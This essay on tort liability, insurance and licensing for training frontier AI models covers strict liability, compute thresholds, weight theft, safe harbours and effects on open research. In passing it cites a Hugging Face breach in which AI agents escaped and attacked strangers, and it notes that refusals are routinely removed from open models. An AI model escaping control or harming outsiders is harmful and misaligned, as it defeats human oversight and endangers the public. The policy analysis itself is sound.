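Strict liability for harm gives developers less reason to avoid testing, because they have to pay for the harm whether or not they tested the model. Testing can then save them money by revealing a danger while they can still delete the model or protect it better.

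Ramakrishnan thinks this is at best a partial solution. If a company's own files show that it knew about a danger, a jury may still award punitive damages or higher damages for pain and suffering. Strict liability may also make companies more reluctant to create evidence about causation, because proof that a model caused harm is more expensive for them when they can't defend themselves by showing reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's example is a company choosing between an open-weight release and a closed one. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show that the attacker used the open model, since nobody logged the requests, so the company has a reason to choose the open release even though it is more dangerous. Under negligence, the company would at least have to worry that a jury would find that choice careless.

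Access logs and hidden identifying marks in the weights would help investigators trace a stolen copy of a model to its developer. A developer that expects to pay for every harm it can be linked to may also decide, before release, to do without them. A rule that imposes liability for training should therefore require both, and could let courts presume that a missing log would have helped the victims.

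Another advantage of negligence is that it can inform the public, because victims who must prove carelessness have a reason to investigate a company's internal decisions. Several families who have sued OpenAI over deaths, for example, allege that it compressed months of planned safety testing for a chatbot into a week. Under strict liability, their lawyers would have less reason to look for such evidence. The loss of information would be greater for unreleased models, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them. Ramakrishnan is nevertheless reluctant to make deserving victims investigate companies for everyone else's benefit.

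Damages should not depend on whether the developer knew the model had a dangerous ability. It is better to penalize developers for failing to test or for hiding test results than for discovering something alarming.

### Runs that stop just below the line

Under a compute threshold, a small change in the size of a training run can cause a large change in liability. If liability began at 10^26 operations, the developer in the theft example could avoid $500 million of expected damages by making a run of exactly that size 1 per cent smaller. The smaller model would be almost as capable and almost as attractive to thieves.

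Developers could also split a training run between companies to stay under a compute threshold. One company might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and pass it to a sister company, which would add another 6 × 10^25. The final model would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would have exceeded the threshold by itself. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting the computation used to train a model and any earlier models it was built from, and by treating companies under common control as one. These rules would still not cover a group of smaller models that work together as a single system.

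The simplest way for a developer to avoid a threshold is to wait until costs fall. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects an ability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. This loophole is minor if the law is meant to gain time, but serious if it is meant to compensate victims.

Ball would regulate companies instead of models, partly because frequent updates blur where one model ends and the next begins. A rule for companies would cover everything they develop, including models for internal use, and would remove the reason to trim a particular training run. But it would give companies a reason to move a risky run into a new company, so it too would need rules on common control.

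### Records, audits and deletion

Weil argues that strict liability has no compliance component, since a company owes the same damages whatever precautions it took. This appeals to developers that want less paperwork, but a victim still has to prove where a model came from, and a developer may need to prove that it deleted one. Both kinds of proof require records of how much computation each training run used, which earlier weights it started from, where the copies went and who could access them. A digital fingerprint of each saved version would let an investigator check whether a file found on a thief's computer exactly matched that version, though any later fine-tuning would change the fingerprint.

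Kierans and colleagues favour safety measures in proportion to what AI can do, and argue that transparency serves everyone's interests. Developers may disagree when transparency means reporting the theft of their best model, because future victims could learn from a prompt report whom to sue. A federal bill from July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), includes unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident", even if the model has not been released and nobody has been hurt.

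An auditor can compare a company's declared training runs with its cloud bills and the logs from its chips. The auditor can also try to copy the weights without permission to see whether anyone notices.

Deleting a model does not remove copies that have already been stolen, so a developer that deletes a model in March could still owe damages in December for a theft in February. Deletion may also conflict with the developer's duty to preserve evidence once the developer expects a lawsuit. A statute could let the developer give a sealed copy to a court or government laboratory and then delete its own.

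### Finding a hidden run

An illegal training run has no victim to report it, so the government has to find it. Ball notes that AI chips are physical goods, which officials can track much more easily than software. Large runs also need a lot of electricity. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would use 70 megawatts, which the local power company would almost certainly notice. But the company can't tell from the meter whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a developer could spread the work over several sites.

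Officials would therefore need customer records from cloud companies and help from insiders. Shavell observes that when private people know who broke the law, paying them for the information can be cheaper than sending investigators to find it. Dozens of engineers might know about an illegal training run, and a $10 million reward would tempt some of them to report it.

If detection is uncertain, the penalty has to be larger. The standard economic formula sets it at the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender. For a training run with an expected harm of $500 million and a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would have to be $2 billion. The formula also applies to damages. If victims could trace only half of all thefts to the right developer, ordinary compensation would provide half the deterrence.

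### Training abroad, state borders and older weights

A developer might avoid an act-based rule by training in a country that does not have one. A harm-based rule is harder to escape, because a country's courts can often hear claims from people injured there, and can enforce a judgment if the company has property in the country. Otherwise, the victims need a foreign court to enforce it. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible.

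American states face a smaller version of the same problem. A California company might train a model in Texas, and thieves abroad might steal it and use it to injure people in Ohio. Ohio could let its injured residents sue, but it would have little basis for punishing the training itself. If Texas punished the training, the company could train its models in a rented data centre in Oklahoma instead.

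Weil thinks strict liability avoids a confusing patchwork of state laws because it gives developers the same incentive everywhere, to make the system safe enough to justify the potential damages. This is mostly right, though states could still choose different thresholds, exemptions and definitions of catastrophe. A greater weakness is that one state's law may cover only a fraction of the harm. If a tenth of the losses in the theft example fell within that law, the developer would count only $50 million of the $500 million and would have no reason to spend $100 million on security.

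A federal rule would solve that problem, but Congress might choose a weaker one. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security + Technology, describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June for "reverse federalism," which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The state laws already in force mostly require transparency. If Congress adopted them as a ceiling, it could prevent states from imposing strict liability for training.

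Weights that predate the law need separate treatment. Legislatures can often apply new civil liability to old conduct if they say so clearly. A new law cannot change a developer's past decision to train a model, but it can influence whether the developer keeps the weights. A grace period like the one for bump stocks would let developers delete or secure their old models before they became liable for later thefts. Applying the new liability to thefts that had already happened might compensate some victims but could not prevent those thefts.

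### A safe harbour for certified developers

Ball's main proposal is to reward careful developers by protecting them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. A developer could choose to submit to a private body that the government authorises and oversees. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain this protection, known as a safe harbour. Several certifiers would compete on price and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing to be the most lenient.

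*How Should AI Liability Work*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, concedes that supporters of liability have a point in hoping to start a "race to the top" on safety.

If a safe harbour covered theft, the results would be much like those in the negligence row of the earlier table. The certifier would require the $100 million of security, the victims would bear the remaining risk, and the developer would train both models. The developer would have more certainty than under negligence because it would know the standard in advance. It might also be more willing to test if it could show worrying results to a certifier without giving them to victims' lawyers.

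But the proposed protection covers only misuse by customers. Read literally, it would leave a certified developer open to ordinary negligence claims over theft of the weights or a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which no customer caused. A legislature could therefore combine the two ideas, with a safe harbour for customers' misuse after release and strict liability for theft before it. Neither camp has much reason to like this compromise, but it would apply the strictest rule while the developer has most control over the weights.

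An Illinois bill would protect developers more than Ball's proposal would, and require less of them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also known as SB 3444, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Developers would not need certification from a private body. They could also qualify for this protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

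PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that the bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The bill would therefore shield developers from liability for many of the catastrophes for which the ARCH Act would make them strictly liable. The Illinois bill requires publication before a model's release, so it is unclear what a developer would have to publish about a model it never releases.

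Safe harbours have had little legislative success. California's SB 813, which would have given private certifiers a role much like the one Ball describes, stalled in the state Senate in 2025. The Illinois bill was still in committee in April 2026, with a deadline on the 24th.

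## Insurance and the ability to pay

A developer that goes bankrupt pays less than it owes, even if no safe harbour has reduced its liability. A developer that would go bankrupt after any serious accident therefore has less reason to prevent one, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, which works only if insurers will sell the cover and can assess the risk.

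### A developer with $5 billion

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of that harm is 2 per cent unless the developer adopts one of three safety regimes, which differ in cost and effect.

Under strict liability, the developer would owe $200 billion after a catastrophe but could lose only $5 billion. With the basic regime, its expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of $5 billion, or $50 million. The regime itself costs $10 million, which makes $60 million in all. The cost to society includes the whole of the expected harm:

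| Safety regime | Price of the regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic regime, which costs society about five times as much as the comprehensive one. If the catastrophe happened, victims would recover 2.5 cents for every dollar they lost.

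Insurance for the full $200 billion would reverse the developer's choice if the premium matched the risk. The premium would be $2 billion under the basic regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one, so the developer's costs would equal society's. If the insurer could not tell the regimes apart and charged the same price for all of them, the developer would gain nothing from better precautions and might take none. The developer would also not buy full cover voluntarily, because its cheapest insured option costs $400 million and staying uninsured costs $60 million.

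Strict liability can work even if the developer can't pay the whole $200 billion. On these figures, the advanced regime becomes the developer's cheapest option once it has more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive regime does once it has more than $37.5 billion to lose. Properly priced insurance of $33 billion, on top of the developer's own assets, would be enough to make the comprehensive regime cheapest.

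### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a company faces ruin. A strictly liable developer loses everything after a catastrophe, no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, a careful developer might keep its $5 billion, so it has more reason to take precautions.

His figures only partly support this. If courts would expect the advanced regime, the developer can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, or adopt the basic regime at an expected cost of $60 million. It chooses the advanced regime, which is a better result than under strict liability. But if courts would expect the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million while the basic regime still costs $60 million, so the developer chooses the basic regime and takes less care than it would under the less demanding standard. Meeting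 the comprehensive standard would be worthwhile only if the developer had over $30 billion at stake, not far below the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

His argument is stronger where precautions limit the size of a disaster rather than its likelihood. He describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. A developer faces much the same decision before release when it considers whether to remove a dangerous ability from weights it plans to keep.

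Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing may save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyers can't make that argument, so he expects businesspeople and programmers to make more of the decisions.

### What developers could pay in 2026

The largest developers now have far more than $5 billion. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, put the base offering at about $81 billion and the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion.

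That value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits, and a catastrophe traced to the company would destroy many of them. Existing shareholders also sold some of the shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. If a company with such commitments failed, injured people would usually be paid after secured lenders and share what remained with suppliers.

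Even so, half of the $81 billion would exceed the $37.5 billion at which strict liability works in Ramakrishnan's example. With a $200 billion harm, his example fits a start-up better than the biggest companies. If harms reached trillions of dollars, every developer would probably be judgment-proof.

### Pricing a training run

A car insurer can set a new driver's premium using data on millions of past accidents. An insurer that covered a model from the start of training would have almost no past claims to use, and the model would not yet exist.

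An insurer could base the initial premium on the planned computation and the developer's security, then adjust it after tests showed what the model could do. That would give the developer another reason to avoid tests that might produce alarming results. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) discusses the same problem with laboratories that report accidents, and suggests forbidding insurers to raise premiums afterwards. Under such a rule, an AI insurer would have to charge every developer more at the outset.

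Some of the risk of theft is easier to assess, because the insurer can inspect locks, logs and staff access, or pay someone to try to steal the weights. But it cannot easily estimate how hard a foreign intelligence service will try. Cyber insurance policies often exclude major attacks by states. If insurers excluded them here too, the policy would not cover the thefts for which victims would struggle most to prove negligence.

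Liability policies commonly last a year, but a stolen model can do harm much later. Suppose thieves copy the weights in 2027 and use them to cause injuries in 2033. Some policies cover claims made during the policy year, and others cover injuries that happen during it. A 2027 policy of either kind would not cover the 2033 injuries, and the developer might have gone out of business by then. A statute would have to require the 2027 insurer to cover injuries resulting from a theft that year, whenever they occurred. The insurer would then need to hold money for years against a loss that might never occur.

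Several developers could also incur large losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers five of them, each with a 1 per cent annual chance of a $20 billion loss. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that two or more claim in the same year is about one in 1,000. If all five use the same flawed security software, the insurer may face a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion at once. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second.

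Competition among insurers may make the pricing worse. The insurer that most underestimates the danger will offer the lowest premium and win the business, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Farquhar and colleagues expect experienced insurers to allow for this. They also point out that insurers already price terrorism and cyberattack coverage using models that are far from certain.

### Exclusions and the cover on sale

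Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risk. General liability insurance ordinarily pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. Since January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered forms that exclude generative AI from this insurance, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and found no replacement product from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. By September, the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of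 CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

These reports mainly concern businesses that use AI, such as building contractors, and do not show how many developers have lost cover. The wording of the exclusions could still matter to the victims of an unreleased model. If someone used stolen weights to design a pathogen, the developer's insurer would argue that the deaths arose from generative AI, and the developer might reply that they arose from the theft. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

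Developers can buy some insurance, though apparently not much. OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15 per cent of a $200 billion loss. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker helping OpenAI, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models, and that insurers could not afford a mistake that caused losses in many places at once.

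Anthropic gave investors a similar warning before its IPO. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that the company's policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's further warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise. Because companies have reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, the filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that Anthropic has not found anyone to insure one.

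Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurers did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller bill than such a disaster could bring. Sellers also reports that the company has given unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses. EconoFact describes AI companies that have considered "self-insuring" by reserving investors' money for claims. Such a reserve helps victims only if the company cannot spend it on other things, such as chips, when money is short.

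### Damages, fines and prison

An insurer can pay the damages a developer owes to victims, but it can't take on a prison sentence for the developer. Courts also generally refuse to let insurers pay criminal fines, because the offender would then go unpunished. Some policies cover legal defence costs until a conviction.

A developer must pay an act-based penalty itself, even when it has plenty of insurance. This makes the penalty useful for deterrence but can hurt victims. If a developer with $5 billion pays a $2 billion fine for unlicensed training, only $3 billion is left to compensate anyone its model later injures. A statute could require the fine to be held in reserve for them.

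If a developer commits a crime, its insurer might also refuse to pay the victims, since policies often exclude knowingly illegal acts. British law addresses a similar problem by making motor insurers pay many victims even when the insurer could refuse to pay the driver. A training law that combined licensing with compulsory insurance would need the same protection, or the victims of an illegal training run would be worse off than the victims of a legal one.

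### The Price-Anderson Act

Insurers once avoided nuclear power too, because the possible losses were enormous, hardly anyone knew how to estimate them, and there were too few customers to make the effort worthwhile. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the US system for nuclear power as one of strict liability for operators, who must buy as much insurance as the market will sell. More precisely, since 1966 the law has made operators give up most of their defences after a serious release of radiation. If the damage exceeds one operator's insurance, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which stood at more than $10 billion in 2017. Liability is capped, and if the damage exceeds the cap, victims must ask Congress for further compensation.

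The operators do not have to set their contributions aside in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think this leaves the whole industry with a large uninsured risk, and suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of money. Investors in these bonds put up the money beforehand, earn interest on it, and lose it if the disaster happens. Advance funding would matter more for AI, because after a catastrophe investors might sell shares in every AI developer at the same time as those developers had to pay billions into the pool.

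A pool that compensates victims well can still be a poor deterrent. Suppose five developers each promise $10 billion. Victims would have $50 billion, but a developer whose own liability stopped at $10 billion would choose only the advanced regime in Ramakrishnan's example. If it alone had to cover losses up to a $40 billion cap, it would choose the comprehensive one. The other four members would have a reason to inspect its security, since an accident would cost them a total of $40 billion, but rivals may be reluctant to allow such inspections.

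Reactors are also easier to insure than model weights, because they stay in one place and investigators can usually trace a radiation leak to the plant it came from.

### Weil's compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes compulsory liability insurance for training advanced AI systems as well as deploying them. In his more recent version, the subject of a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), the required cover rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

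A requirement to carry insurance before training combines the two kinds of training rule. The insurer pays only after somebody suffers harm, but a developer without insurance would break the law as soon as it began training. If no insurer would cover a project, the requirement would in effect ban it, so insurers would play the role of a licensing agency.

A developer can't know what its model will be capable of when training begins, so the law would need to set a minimum amount of insurance based on the computation used in training, and a deadline for buying more after a worrying test result. A developer that couldn't get the extra cover by the deadline would have to delete the model's weights or hand them to someone who could.

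Insurance also depends on a liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If a developer owed nothing for harm before release, a policy for that period would be almost free and would not discourage the developer from taking risks.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, studies when insurers reduce harm rather than just pay for it. Insurers can inspect the companies they cover, insist on precautions and fund safety research, but they have sometimes underpriced risks to win business or accepted superficial compliance. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that do not involve a product, because a company's customers put little pressure on it to prevent them. Harm from stolen or internally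 used model weights closely fits that description.

Trout would require insurance for catastrophes but not for routine claims. A single specialist insurer would cover the few large developers, ideally as a mutual, which its customers own. Trout would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they cover, because a developer that insures itself still bears the risk. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, though it did not fund the research. A monopoly keeps insurers from competing to offer the cheapest and least demanding policy, but it would leave a developer with no other insurer to turn to if the price were wrong.

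### Punitive damages for uninsurable harm

In the worst cases, the damages would exceed any plausible insurance. In his Noema essay, Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company, so it would have no more financial reason to avoid killing two million people than one million.

Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks earlier, through punitive damages in cases that do much less harm but reveal the same danger. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is to make the amount developers expect to pay roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. Suppose there are 100 smaller incidents for every catastrophe of the same kind costing $1 trillion, and a developer and its insurers could pay only $100 billion of that. Spreading the remaining $900 billion over the 100 incidents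 would mean $9 billion in punitive damages for each. Weil would divert part of such awards to a fund for AI safety.

The Hugging Face breach is the kind of incident he has in mind, since it did limited damage but showed that agents could escape and attack strangers. But the award depends on how many such breaches occur for each catastrophe, and nobody knows whether that number is 100 or 100,000.

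American law would also need to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. On that approach, an incident that caused $100 million of harm would support less than $1 billion in punitive damages, not $9 billion. Some states, including California and New York, do not allow insurance against punitive damages, so a large award could bankrupt the developer.

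Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that this use of punitive damages works poorly when a catastrophe is unlikely to come with warning shots. Theft of model weights is probably one example. If police recover stolen weights before anyone uses them, the public has very narrowly escaped harm, but there may be no injured person to sue and so no punitive damages. A penalty for the security failure would cover that case.

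### Insurance for dangerous pathogen research

In 2012 researchers published experiments that had made bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. The US government later commissioned a study of such work, which estimated the risk of accidents in numbers but could describe the benefits only in words. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed pricing the risk and adding it to the cost of the research. If a $1 million project carried a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 billion of harm, funders would treat it as costing $1.1 million and decide whether the science was worth that much.

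One way to price the risk is to require insurance and impose liability even where nobody was negligent. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England, which they attribute to badly maintained drains. Nobody could show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost. Universities often self-insure, but neither they nor the largest insurers could pay for a pandemic, so their proposal allows for a cap on liability and leaves the most extreme risks to regulators.

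The insurance version suits accidents better than deliberate misuse, because a court may never establish that a terrorist relied on a particular laboratory's work. The same difficulty arises when weights are stolen. For these cases, Farquhar and colleagues propose instead that state experts estimate the risk and the laboratory pays a charge before it starts, so that no one has to trace the harm afterwards. However, officials have no profit at stake in getting the estimate right and may give way to political pressure.

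A charge on training would be an act-based rule, so victims would get nothing unless the state put the money into a fund for them. But it largely avoids the judgment-proof problem, for the same reason Shavell gives for penalising acts. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example could afford the charge of $2 billion for the basic regime or $200 million for the comprehensive one, and would choose the comprehensive regime. If officials underestimated the risk tenfold, the charges would be $200 million for the basic regime, $100 million for the advanced one and $20 million for the comprehensive one. The developer would then choose the advanced regime, which is still safer than the one it would choose under strict liability without insurance.

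## Effects on open research and open-weight models

A large company could treat an insurance premium or a charge on training as another business cost, but the same bill might end a project run by a university laboratory or a group of volunteers. Whether these groups would have to pay depends on how the law is drafted, because open AI researchers work with models in quite different ways.

### Small models, borrowed weights and large releases

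Some academics train small models. A training run of 10^22 operations, enough for a modest language model, would cost about $21,000 at the chip prices used earlier. Other researchers download the weights of existing models. They may study how a model works internally, test how easily its refusals can be removed, or fine-tune it for a language its developer ignored. Companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China train large models and publish the weights.

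| Rule | Academic training a small model | Researcher using others' weights | Company publishing a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for harm, above a compute threshold | Exempt | Usually exempt | Liable for harm before and after publication |
| Damages for harm, whatever the model's size | Liable, but probably unable to pay for a serious harm | The same | Liable |
| Licence to train above a threshold | Exempt | Exempt, unless the law counts the original run | Needs a licence |
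| Offence of holding weights with a dangerous ability | Affected if the model is specialised, for example in viral genomes | Affected, even if only studying the file | Affected, along with everyone who downloads the model |
| Strict liability only for theft before release | Little worth stealing | Liable only for a dangerous version kept private | Liable only until publication |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would affect almost no academics, since a training run of that size costs about $210 million. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations. A run of that size costs about $2 million, which a well-funded university could afford.

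The offence of holding dangerous weights is the worst rule for researchers, because it applies regardless of who trained the model. A researcher might download a model to test whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. If the offence required knowing that the weights were dangerous, the researcher would start committing it as soon as the test showed that the model could help.

The civil liberties group CDT (2024) warned the US government that broadly regulating the creation and publication of open models because of speculative risks might undermine democratic values. This warning applies well to a possession offence but has less force against damages, which courts award only for harm that has happened.

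Strict liability limited to theft before release would hardly affect open research, since nobody needs to steal a model that is already public. But a developer that feared theft could end its exposure to liability by publishing the weights itself, which would also make them available to potential thieves. Unless developers are at least as liable for releasing weights as for storing them, the rule will encourage release, which is the more dangerous choice.

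### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The closest measured parallel to a possession offence for model weights is the US restriction on possessing select agents, a list of dangerous germs and toxins. When Congress imposed it in 2001 and 2002, many scientists predicted that research would suffer. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested this in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, excluding reviews and other papers that required no germs, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, as a control.

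The number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose after 2002, but funding rose much faster. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, gives the number of papers per million dollars, from which the cost of each paper follows:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
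| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

An anthrax paper cost more than five times as much as before, and an Ebola paper more than twice as much. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by about half, even though no new law applied to that research. After adjusting for this general rise, the cost per paper was roughly 3.7 times as high as before for anthrax and 1.5 times as high for Ebola.

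Several of the more pessimistic predictions did not come true. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists, no loss of collaboration within the country, and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions came to dominate the field. New researchers entered the field, though many did not stay. American scientists wrote fewer anthrax papers with foreign colleagues, but no fewer Ebola papers. The decline was, surprisingly, in anthrax work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which the laws should have affected least.

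Dias and colleagues could not show how much of the extra cost came from the laws, because the anthrax letters, the new rules and a large increase in biodefence money all came at about the same time. Morse, who helped design the first select agent rules in the 1990s, points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. A vaccine trial in monkeys costs far more than a genetic analysis and may produce no more papers. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. A count of papers also does not measure the laws' benefits. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents between 2004 and 2010, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the laws.

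Scientists' accounts suggest that the laws caused at least some of the loss. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports complaints that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that her clearance for a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998, but that newcomers now waited six to nine months. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40 per cent of researchers said they had had to spend research money on security. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 per cent thought these agents should be regulated.

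For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed people at affected institutions and found that many laboratories had given up their registration after the rules changed in 2005 and 2012. Several had ended or sharply reduced visits by outside scientists. Checking one person's suitability to work with the most dangerous agents could cost over $2,000. The interviews were too few to show how common these problems were, but they revealed a loss that a study of published papers can miss, since a laboratory that closes its programme stops publishing work from it.

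Better-controlled evidence from chemistry points the other way. In 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns in a laboratory fire. Prosecutors brought the first criminal case against an American professor over laboratory safety, and the University of California system tightened its rules. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) followed 592 chemistry laboratories across that system from 2004 to 2017, comparing those that ran experiments with those that did only theory and computing. The experimental laboratories published about 3 per cent less than the others after 2008, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The heaviest users of dangerous chemicals cut back on flammable and unfamiliar ones. But these chemists faced more inspections and training rather than a government register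 and FBI checks.

A register of people who hold dangerous weights would probably cost less than the pathogen rules, because studying weights doesn't require a sealed laboratory. Funding could matter more. Biodefence researchers' total output still grew under their new rules because they also received far more money, but AI safety researchers might face new rules without extra funding.

Prosecuting one researcher can also frighten others. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax-infected tissue. AI researchers routinely keep old model files, and one similar prosecution might lead many of them to delete theirs.

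### The ARCH Act's treatment of open weights and universities

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would not put researchers in prison, because it is a harm-based rule. But its clause on published weights covers reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, and this would affect the companies that researchers depend on.

The bill's general rule has no foreseeability requirement, so in this respect the bill treats publishing a model more leniently than storing one. The difference may be small in practice. People in the field know that users remove refusals from open models, so a publisher could hardly call the results unforeseeable.

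The time limit matters more, because it could give developers a reason to publish ageing models. A developer can be liable for the theft of an unreleased model however old the weights are. If it publishes the model, and courts apply only the open-weight clause, its liability ends five years later. Deleting the model would be safer for everybody, but a company that still needs the model can't do that.

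The clause also covers "other technical artifacts enabling deployment" of a model, which clearly includes a compressed copy of the weights that runs on a laptop. It probably does not include a scientific paper or training code, since a reader would still have to pay to train a model before having anything to deploy. The sponsors should say so, because many academics publish papers and code but no large models.

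The bill exempts accredited institutions of higher education. Suppose a university trains a frontier model on a state-funded computing cluster, and thieves steal the weights and use them to kill 300 people. The university would point out that the exemption does not mention what an institution trains. It could add that the exemption would otherwise be useless, because a university that has never trained a frontier model is not liable under the bill anyway, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

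The victims would point to the next subsection, which says an exempt party must not be "the same person" as any frontier developer in the chain that produced the model. This university is such a developer. Other entries on the list, such as ordinary users, are also unnecessary, which suggests that the drafters meant the list to reassure people. Its heading refers to "unaffiliated downstream parties", and a university that trained the model is not downstream of anyone. The victims have the better argument, but a university might well rely on the exemption until a court ruled otherwise.

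Even if the university won, its staff might still be liable. The exemption protects institutions, but an individual who "conducted or directed" the training run, potentially the professor in charge, might also count as a frontier developer. The exemption also does not cover independent research institutes, which do much the same work as universities but are not places of higher education.

The bill's exemption for universities is questionable. A stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it, and a company could pay a university to do a risky training run. The bill denies the exemption to affiliates under common day-to-day management, but a company can fund research through a grant without sharing management. Requiring developers to carry insurance, with a public subsidy for academic projects, would protect research without leaving victims to bear the loss.

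### Liability for applications or for base models

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development, including by open developers. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. They think that when one company trains a model, another runs it and a third sells a product based on it, the third will usually be responsible for any harm. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar case against California's SB 1047, comparing a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender or a guided bomb.

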